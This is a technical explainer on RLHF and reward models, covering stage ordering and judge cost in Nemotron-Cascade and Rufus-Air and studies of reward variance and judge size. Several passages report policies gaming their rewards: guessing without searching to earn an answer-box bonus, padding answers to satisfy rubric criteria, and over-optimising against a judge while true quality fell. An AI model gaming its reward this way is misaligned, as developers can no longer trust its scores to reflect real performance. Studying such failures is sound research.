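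with both probabilities conditional on the text so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.10. GRPO gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage, so distillation provides much more detailed feedback. In 52 steps it raised the score on ArenaHard v2's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, while RLHF from the same checkpoint reached 80.7 in 160 steps. That isn't the full cost, though, since the chat teacher had already been through RLHF.

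Wang and colleagues found that putting instruction training before RLHF gave much worse results. Yang and colleagues put instruction training first because RLHF with the generative judge hardly affected instruction following. On IFBench, a harder test of checkable instructions than IFEval, they report 83.1% after instruction training and 82.9% for the final model. This early instruction training also produced a good teacher for distillation.

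The large generative reward model may have prevented the drop in IFEval scores, as Wang and colleagues had suggested it might, but so could any of several changes that made RLHF much gentler this time. It ran for about 30 steps instead of 800, with a KL coefficient of 0.03 instead of zero, and only in reasoning mode, because training in both modes had badly damaged instruction following. At 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per step, it used about 61,000 responses, a thirteenth of the earlier number.

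Yang and colleagues conclude that no single order is best for every model, and that developers should choose the order in which the stages interfere least with each other. Results from NVIDIA's own models support this. RLHF was most useful as an opening stage when the SFT model was wordy and the reward model was a simple scorer. With better SFT data and a different judge, the team could run RLHF later.

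### The cost of a large judge

GRPO makes a reward model this large affordable. By the memory arithmetic used above for InstructGPT, the 8B Nemotron-Cascade policy takes up 16 × 8 = 128 GB in training and the frozen 72B reward model 2 × 72 = 144 GB, for a total of 272 GB. Had NVIDIA used PPO and copied the reward model into the value function, as OpenAI did, the total would have been

$$16 \times (8 + 72) + 2 \times 72 = 1{,}424 \text{ GB}$$

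For Nemotron 3 Nano, the policy takes up 506 GB of memory and the judge another 470 GB. The judge takes up that much because all 235 billion of its parameters must be in memory, even though only 22 billion are active for each token.

A generative judge also has to write out its reasoning for every comparison. To estimate the compute roughly, suppose a prompt has 500 tokens, each final answer has 1,000, and the judge writes 2,000. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. The table compares three ways to score 16 responses to one prompt.

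| | Judgements | Tokens read or written | Operations (10¹⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72B scoring model | 16 | 24,000 | 3.5 |
| 235B-A22B judge, circle of comparisons | 16 | 72,000 | 3.2 |
| 235B-A22B judge, every pair | 120 | 540,000 | 23.8 |

When it compares responses in a circle, the generative judge needs about as many operations as the 72B scorer, because fewer of its parameters are active. It would still be slower, since it must write its 2,000 tokens one at a time, while the scorer reads a whole response in a single pass. Both use more compute than the policy needs to write the responses. If Nemotron 3 Nano wrote 6,000 tokens per response, including its reasoning, all 16 responses would take about 0.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly a fifth of what the judge uses.

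For Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues compared every pair of responses to get a more reliable reward. This took 15,360 comparisons per step of 128 prompts, against 2,048 for *Nemotron 3 Nano*. It was practical partly because RLHF lasted only about 30 steps. They also left the reward model out of instruction training to save compute, relying on later stages to restore chat quality. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA used the reward model in both the long multi-environment stage and RLHF.

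A judge of fixed size needs less compute relative to the policy as the policy grows. The same 235B model has only 1.9 times as many total parameters as Nemotron 3 Super, and 1.7 times as many active parameters. Rufus-Air nevertheless pairs a 106B policy with a much smaller 8B reward model.

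## Rufus-Air: an 8B reward model for a 106B policy, applied last

For Rufus-Air, Amazon used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to train a policy with 106 billion, 12 billion of them active. The ratio of reward model to policy size is 0.075, or 0.67 counting only the policy's active parameters. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes the whole recipe: SFT, then six stages of reinforcement learning on particular skills, then RLHF. NVIDIA had put RLHF first among the reinforcement learning stages for Nemotron-Cascade. Amazon started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It used public SFT data and an existing reward model, and paid for no new human annotation.

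### Nine million public examples

The SFT data contained 9.01 million samples from 17 public datasets. Amazon used the responses as released. Models such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS had written many of them, so Rufus-Air learned indirectly from other developers' models. One of the datasets is for research use only, which a company copying the recipe would have to consider.

| Category | Share of samples | Share of trained tokens | Trained tokens per sample |
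|---|---|---|---|
| General tool use | 39.6% | 14.2% | 1,100 |
| General chat | 17.7% | 12.2% | 2,100 |
| Science and technology | 15.1% | 8.8% | 1,700 |
| Maths | 12.7% | 29.4% | 6,900 |
| Code | 8.8% | 15.7% | 5,400 |
| Coding agents | 6.1% | 19.7% | 9,700 |

The loss includes only the assistant's tokens, all weighted equally, so a category's share of tokens is a better guide to its influence than its share of samples. Most of Rufus-Air's training samples were tool use, but maths and coding agents supplied almost half of the tokens from less than a fifth of the samples.

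Amazon ran SFT for three epochs, which took about 13 days on 512 GPUs. The training loss dropped each time the data repeated, from 0.42 at the end of the first epoch to 0.34 at the end of the third, but test scores levelled off within the first epoch. Amazon therefore began reinforcement learning from step 3,799 of 7,112, about 1.6 epochs in, and did not use the remaining 47% of the SFT run for the final model.

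Chang and colleagues argue that SFT builds capabilities and is not only a warm-up for reinforcement learning. Their evidence is a comparison with Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air assistant, which starts from the same base model and has been through reinforcement learning.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Rufus-Air after SFT | Final Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 83.0 | 88.3 | 95.4 |
| IFBench, harder instructions | 33.6 | 57.8 | 76.9 |
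| AIME 2025, maths | 84.2 | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| AIME 2026, maths | 86.5 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 73.9 | 68.2 | 75.6 |

The claim holds up well in competition maths. Seven further stages left both AIME scores slightly lower, though repeated tests of the same checkpoint differed by as much as 4.6 points. Reinforcement learning added much more to instruction following. The table has no scores for the base model, so we can't use it to separate what the model learned in SFT from what it learned in pretraining. Several of the datasets contain DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so SFT partly passed on abilities that another model had gained through reinforcement learning.

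### Ordering stages by how easily the reward is gamed

Amazon ordered the later stages so that basic skills come before advanced ones, and rewards that are hard to game come before those that are easy to game.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | programs that check answers | GPQA Diamond | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | unit tests | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 75.9 |
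| Instruction following | programs and a language-model judge | Multi-challenge, long conversations | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | programs that check the outcome | Tau2-Retail, customer service | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | software tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | judge with a reference answer | BrowseComp, web research | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | learned reward model | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |

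The second principle is meant to prevent over-optimisation, which *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found in policies trained against ordinary language-model judges.

Instruction following is the exception because its reward relies partly on a judge, yet it comes before two agent stages with entirely rule-based rewards. Chang and colleagues argue that following instructions is close to what the policy already does, which leaves little room to game the judge, and they saw no serious reward hacking.

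That explanation is doubtful. The Multi-challenge score rose by 24.7 points, the largest gain of any stage, so the policy had a lot to learn. The design of the reward may have mattered more. A response earned a reward only if it met every criterion on a list of mandatory ones. When the team added optional criteria, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the policy began to write long, redundant answers aimed at covering as many as possible.

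Rule-based rewards can be gamed too. In the search stage, Amazon at first gave a bonus for putting a final answer in the required box. The policy learned to collect it by guessing without searching, so Amazon removed the bonus.

Chang and colleagues also argue that running a stage later shortens the time spent optimising a gameable reward, but each reward applies only during its own stage, so moving the stage doesn't in itself change that time. The order determines which stages start from a policy that may have learned to exploit the reward model, and with RLHF last, none do. But then no later stage can repair damage from RLHF, whereas in Nemotron-Cascade, instruction training came after RLHF and repaired the drop it had caused in IFEval scores.

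Amazon did not test RLHF in any other position. Chang and colleagues present the order as one that worked, and say that earlier experiments and the computing budget shaped it. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on experience instead of full ablations. They report one comparison, in which instruction training gained more after reasoning training than directly after SFT.

Amazon handled an unreliable reward another way in the search stage, where the judge, Qwen3-32B, didn't always give the same answer the same score. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can give a small grading error as much weight as a real success, so Amazon removed the division. In two runs that differed only in this setting, scores on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 without the division and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

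According to Interconnects, Zhipu's newer GLM-5 follows a similar order, with reasoning first, agent tasks next and general reinforcement learning last. Amazon did not try merging specialist models by distillation.

### An off-the-shelf reward model

Amazon added RLHF because final answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because none of those stages explicitly checked answers for harmful or incoherent content. The aim was concise, helpful and harmless responses.

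The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open model from Skywork AI. Skywork had already collected human labels, which is partly why Amazon needed no new ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 20 annotators checked preference pairs over about nine months, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples, and automatic filtering extended the set to 26 million pairs. In a trial on one round of data, human checking raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models without human guidance raised it by 0.1.

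Careful data made up for the Qwen3-8B version's smaller size on seven reward model benchmarks, where it averaged 79.3, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Skywork trained no model above 8 billion parameters because of the cost of training and deployment, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models gain more.

On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the reward model scored 94.0 on safety but only 49.1 on judging whether a response followed precise instructions. Skywork's version based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.7 and 66.2. Chang and colleagues don't explain why they chose the weaker model.

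Chang and colleagues say they wanted an open reward model that others could use to reproduce the recipe. Saving memory was probably not the main reason for using a small one. By the arithmetic used for InstructGPT, the policy takes 16 × 106 = 1,696 GB in training and the reward model takes 16 GB. A reward model as large as the policy would have taken 212 GB, which raises the total by only 11% because GRPO needs no value function.

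### Three candidate prompt sets

Amazon considered prompts from three public preference datasets. It removed pairs with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses and scored the rest with the Skywork model.

| | Arena Human Preference | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 84,402 | 38,459 | 112,052 |
| Valid pairs | 53,502 | 29,506 | 75,815 |
| Average score, preferred response | 17.06 | 9.60 | −4.23 |
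| Average score, rejected response | 12.08 | 2.95 | −8.41 |
| Average tokens, preferred response | 1,055 | 439 | 79 |
| Average tokens, rejected response | 624 | 373 | 73 |

These are Bradley–Terry scores, so they can't be used to rank the datasets against one another.

HelpSteer3 worked badly in training, even though it has the widest average gap between preferred and rejected responses, at 6.65 points. The reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues found that HelpSteer3's broader and more complex instructions were hard for the reward model to score consistently. A likely reason the wide gap didn't help is that the recorded pairs often contain an obviously worse response, while the policy's own responses to a prompt are all fairly good and differ in subtler ways.

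Prompts for instruction following and agent tasks were unsuitable for the same reason. The reward model couldn't reliably assess whether a response met a complicated set of constraints, which is consistent with its low score on precise instructions.

HH-RLHF, the conversations Anthropic collected from crowdworkers in 2022, also caused trouble at first, because training on the unfiltered set noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. For the final run, Amazon kept only the prompts whose recorded responses had passed the validity check, about two thirds of the total. The policy never saw the recorded responses in this stage, so filtering on them presumably helped because broken responses often accompany broken or incomplete prompts.

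Amazon used only the prompts from HH-RLHF during training and ignored its preference labels, which was probably wise. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of several dozen public datasets, and the one trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness and red-teaming data had the lowest average score, 44.8, compared with 69.4 for the best. Ignoring the labels kept their faults from affecting the policy directly, since every reward came from the Skywork model scoring a newly generated response.

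These trials are useful warnings, but Chang and colleagues describe the damage without giving scores. They also don't report a result for the Arena prompts, so it is unclear why they chose not to use those prompts.

### The length penalty

Without length control, a reward model like this one can make a policy very wordy. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on Arena prompts, using Skywork's Llama-based 8B reward model. The average answer on Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

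Amazon reduced the reward-model score of over-length responses in proportion to their length, but only if the score was positive. Chang and colleagues don't explain why negative scores were exempt. The exemption would make sense if the penalty multiplies the score, since halving a score of −4 would raise it to −2 and so reward the extra length.

The weakness of this rule is that a Bradley–Terry score of zero has no special meaning. If every score for a prompt were 5 points lower, a long response that had scored 4 would score −1 and not be penalized.

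Li and colleagues avoid the problem by first subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt and converting the difference to a reward *R* between 0 and 1. They then divide by a factor that grows with length:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where ℓ is the response's length and ℓ̄ is the average length in its group. With α at 0.33, the value they chose, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A bad answer has little reward to begin with, so the policy gains little by shortening it. This kept Qwen3-8B's answers at 1,178 tokens, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, slightly above the 90.6 it reached without the penalty.

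When Li and colleagues instead added a separate reward for brevity, the policy's answers became shorter but worse, whatever weight they gave that reward. Rewarding brevity doesn't always have this effect, since NVIDIA had added a length term for Nemotron 3 Nano with no loss of accuracy.

### Better chat scores, but no safety test

Amazon kept the checkpoint from iteration 29. With 768 prompts per iteration and five responses to each, training up to that point used about 22,000 prompts, less than a third of the prompt set, and about 111,000 responses. RLHF in Nemotron-Cascade used roughly 820,000 responses.

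| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The chat gains are large for such a short run, and the other scores hardly moved. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the Arena-Hard responses, so the improvement doesn't depend on the Skywork model's scores. But the team monitored reward-model scores on Arena-Hard prompts during training, so the test was not entirely separate from development. Creative writing remained a weak point, with GLM-4.5-Air at 60.3 and Nemotron 3 Super at 61.5. Amazon hasn't tried a reward model tuned for style.

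Whether RLHF made Rufus-Air less harmful is unknown. The benchmarks cover instructions, chat, reasoning, coding, search and tool use, but none measures harmful answers or false refusals. None of the six SFT categories is devoted to safety, whereas safety made up 12% of the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT mixture. To prevent excessive refusals, Amazon cut back on examples in which the right response was to decline during instruction training, but it doesn't report testing whether this worked. It also doesn't say how many of the 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF were red-teaming prompts, so the amount of safety training in the last stage is unclear.

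## Later experiments that vary the reward model

Amazon paired an 8B reward model with a 106B policy, and NVIDIA paired a 72B reward model with an 8B policy. Three studies varied the size or accuracy of the reward model and kept most of the training the same. Larger reward models usually led to better policies, but more accurate ones often didn't.

### Reward models of 9B and 32B

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9B policy against 9B and 32B reward models, which were 1 and 3.6 times the policy's size. Both reward models learned from the same data, which was about 40% general chat. The rest was maths and code, where labels could indicate whether an answer was correct.

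The table shows the results with PPO, using 4 or 16 responses to each prompt. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects.

| Reward model | Responses per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
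| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

With four responses per prompt, the average gain over SFT was 1.6 points with the smaller reward model and 2.8 with the larger one. With 16 responses, the difference fell to 0.6 points, so extra sampling partly compensated for a smaller reward model. GRPO gave similar averages.

The 32B reward model did better on all four reasoning tests, but the 9B one did clearly better on the chat questions in AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well a model meets users' preferences. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model overfitted noise in the preference data. They didn't test this, but it would fit the results, since labels for maths and code are much cleaner than people's preferences between chat responses. In NVIDIA's comparison of reward models from 7B to 72B, the largest gave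 the best chat results, perhaps because NVIDIA had removed near-ties from its preference data, which left less noise to overfit.

Larger policies gained less from RLHF. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B one. The gain also shrank with a 200B reward model, which was never smaller than the policy, so the falling ratio of reward model size to policy size can't be the whole explanation. A stronger policy also has less room to improve.

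### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that the speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Their measure is reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses, *y* and *y′*, drawn independently from the policy:

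$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Their main theorem gives a minimum training time for raising the average reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to *V*^(−1/3), where *V* is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts. A reward variance 1,000 times smaller therefore makes the minimum ten times longer. The minimum applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is.

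The theorem covers policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. These methods make a response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If all the responses the policy is likely to write score close to that average, every update is tiny.

Suppose a policy writes response A half the time and response B half the time, and A is better. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both models rank the pair with 100% accuracy, but their reward variances are 0.25 and 0.0001. In a simple model of training in which each response has its own parameter, the policy moves towards A at a rate proportional to the gap between the scores. Without a KL penalty, any given shift therefore takes 50 times as long with the second reward model. The theorem's minimum time is only about 14 times as long, so the actual slowdown can be much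 greater than the theorem guarantees.

A KL penalty also limits how far the policy eventually moves. With β at 0.05, the value Razin and colleagues used, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective would write A almost every time with the wide gap but only 60% of the time with the narrow one.

Multiplying every score by 50 would fix this example, and Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But a single multiplier doesn't help if a reward model separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others. GRPO rescales scores within each prompt, which would make the two reward models in the example equivalent but also enlarges meaningless differences.

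Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a complete proof and 0 to anything else. If a policy writes a complete proof 30% of the time, the reward variance is 0.21. If it writes one only 0.1% of the time, the variance is 0.001, and training makes very little progress. Razin and colleagues proved that which of two reward models trains faster can therefore depend on the policy, with each model training one group of policies quickly and another arbitrarily slowly.

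### An accurate reward model that trained slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, much as OpenAI had used a gold model in 2022. The policy was a 2.8B model after SFT. They trained five reward models from it, varying the mix of training pairs from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' responses. They made a sixth by multiplying the true reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This kept every ranking correct but nearly eliminated the differences in score on those prompts.

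| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Shrunken true reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence.

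After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The researchers tested only six reward models, one of which they had built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. When they repeated the experiment in four variations with a 1B policy, the correlation with reward variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. The theorem shows that very low variance slows training, but variance is a weaker guide to which of several ordinary reward models will work best.

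Razin and colleagues also trained several policies of up to about 3 billion parameters against four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between starting policies, and it was not always the most accurate one. In the main set of runs, the reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training increased the reward from this model the most, but the model was too inaccurate for this to produce the largest gain in true reward.

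### Judges from 0.6B to 14B

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested generative reward models on creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They first fine-tuned a 32B model to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes. Its predictions matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used this model as the gold judge and trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its verdicts for other pairs of stories.

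Each size of judge came in two versions. A verdict-only judge, trained by SFT, named the better story immediately. A reasoning judge, trained by GRPO to reach the right verdict, wrote out its reasoning first.

The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and learned by online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to new pairs of responses from the current policy. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the verdicts conflicted, the trainer discarded the pair. The gold judge then rated the policies on the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

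Training with a larger judge produced a better policy, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With verdict-only judges, a 4B policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a 4B judge, 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge. The 231-point gap between the highest and lowest of these ratings corresponds to the policy trained with the 14B judge winning 79% of comparisons against the one trained with the 4B judge. With reasoning judges the trend was less regular, and the policy trained with the 8B judge was rated slightly higher (1,507) than the one trained with the 14B judge (1,451).

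A larger policy also helped. An 8B policy with a 4B verdict-only judge peaked at 1,736, close to the peak of the 4B policy with the 14B judge. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, so, as in the 2022 experiments, larger judges may have looked better partly because they shared more of the gold judge's mistakes.

### Better on fixed data, worse in training

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the policies trained with them had lower peak ratings in seven of eight settings.

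| Policy | Judge | Peak lead with the verdict-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero. They account for chance in the comparisons but not for differences between training runs, and each setting had only one run per judge.

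More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. The accuracy of a 4B reasoning judge rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but training with the 250-step version produced the better policy.

One run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge showed clear over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (Raychev and colleagues calculated these ratings separately, so they aren't comparable with the ones above.) With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked earliest, at around step 130, followed by the 4B policy at around step 320 and the two smaller ones near the end of the run of about 460 steps. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one. The two results don't necessarily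 conflict, because a larger policy may move further in each step.

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in format, so the comparison does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse. The gold judge may also have favoured policies trained with judges that resembled it, because it was itself a verdict-only model trained by SFT.

A check with another judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, gives some reason to suspect this. It compared 80 pairs of stories by 4B policies, with one story in each pair from each of the two policies at its peak gold rating. Stories from the policies trained with verdict-only judges won 42 of the 80 comparisons: 17 of 40 when the judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. If Qwen3-235B's choices had matched the gold ratings, those stories would have won about 27 and 33 comparisons, respectively. The sample is too small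 to settle the matter, and no people rated the stories.

Highly rated policies could also lack variety. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge began with the same line at that policy's peak. A judge that compares two stories written for one prompt cannot detect that stories for other prompts begin the same way.

Raychev and colleagues also varied β in online DPO with a verdict-only judge. The peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the lowest value they tried, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. Restraining the policy less with a lower β helped, but these runs ended at step 260. In the main experiment, the 4B policy with a 4B verdict-only judge didn't peak until step 420, so any harm from a low β might have appeared later.

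### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

These experiments support NVIDIA's finding for Nemotron-Cascade that a benchmark can help rule out poor reward models but is less useful for choosing between good ones. A benchmark tests how a reward model ranks a fixed set of responses, whereas training depends on how it scores the policy's own responses, which change as the policy learns. A developer can measure the spread of those scores before training with little compute, as Razin and colleagues did using ten responses to each of 500 prompts. Short training runs with the best few candidates would be more informative, if people or an unrelated judge rate the results.

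Benchmarks are a better guide for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking of the responses. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for it, whatever the reward variance. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed similarly in best-of-n sampling, but two of them quickly led to reward hacking under PPO.

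Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four policies of up to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and RLHF results was weak, staying below 0.4, and was sometimes negative.

One reason is that some reward model errors help training. Suppose a policy writes the best response (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 20% of the time and bad ones (−1) otherwise. The average reward is −0.62. In the simple model of training used above, each response's parameter grows in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best response and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response first and can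 stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 would avoid this delay.

Shang and colleagues tried a version of reward model accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

A generative reward model's reasoning may be more informative than its verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. An 8B policy kept improving when Qwen3-14B supplied the reward, but its performance collapsed with the larger RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check the judges' explanations on one benchmark. By its assessment, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons,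 such as preferring a sympathetic reply for its bullet points, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

The judges' accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policies, depending on the benchmark. A score that counted a verdict as correct only if its reasoning was also sound had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. However, the team tested only a handful of judges and had trained some of them to do well on that kind of check.

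Lai and colleagues also found that rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts could make its reasoning worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Raychev and colleagues had also trained their reasoning judges on verdicts alone, so those judges may have had the same problem, but the researchers didn't measure it.

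*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training with the most accurate judge produced the worst policy. Each judge used a small classifier to predict, from a language model's internal activations, whether a response met each criterion on a list. A 4B policy with a starting score of 0.232 then learned to answer science questions through GRPO.

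| Size of judge | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels (F1) | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Xie and colleagues suggest low reward variance as a possible cause, because the larger judges gave many of the policy's responses nearly the same extreme score. GRPO's rescaling enlarges the remaining differences, but these may be mostly noise. For the training run with the 1.7B judge, the team fitted the classifier on less data than for the accuracy test. If they did the same for the other sizes, the judges may have ranked differently by accuracy during training than they do in the table.

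Better benchmarks could more accurately predict how well a reward model works in practice. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a reward model can follow an individual user's preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.
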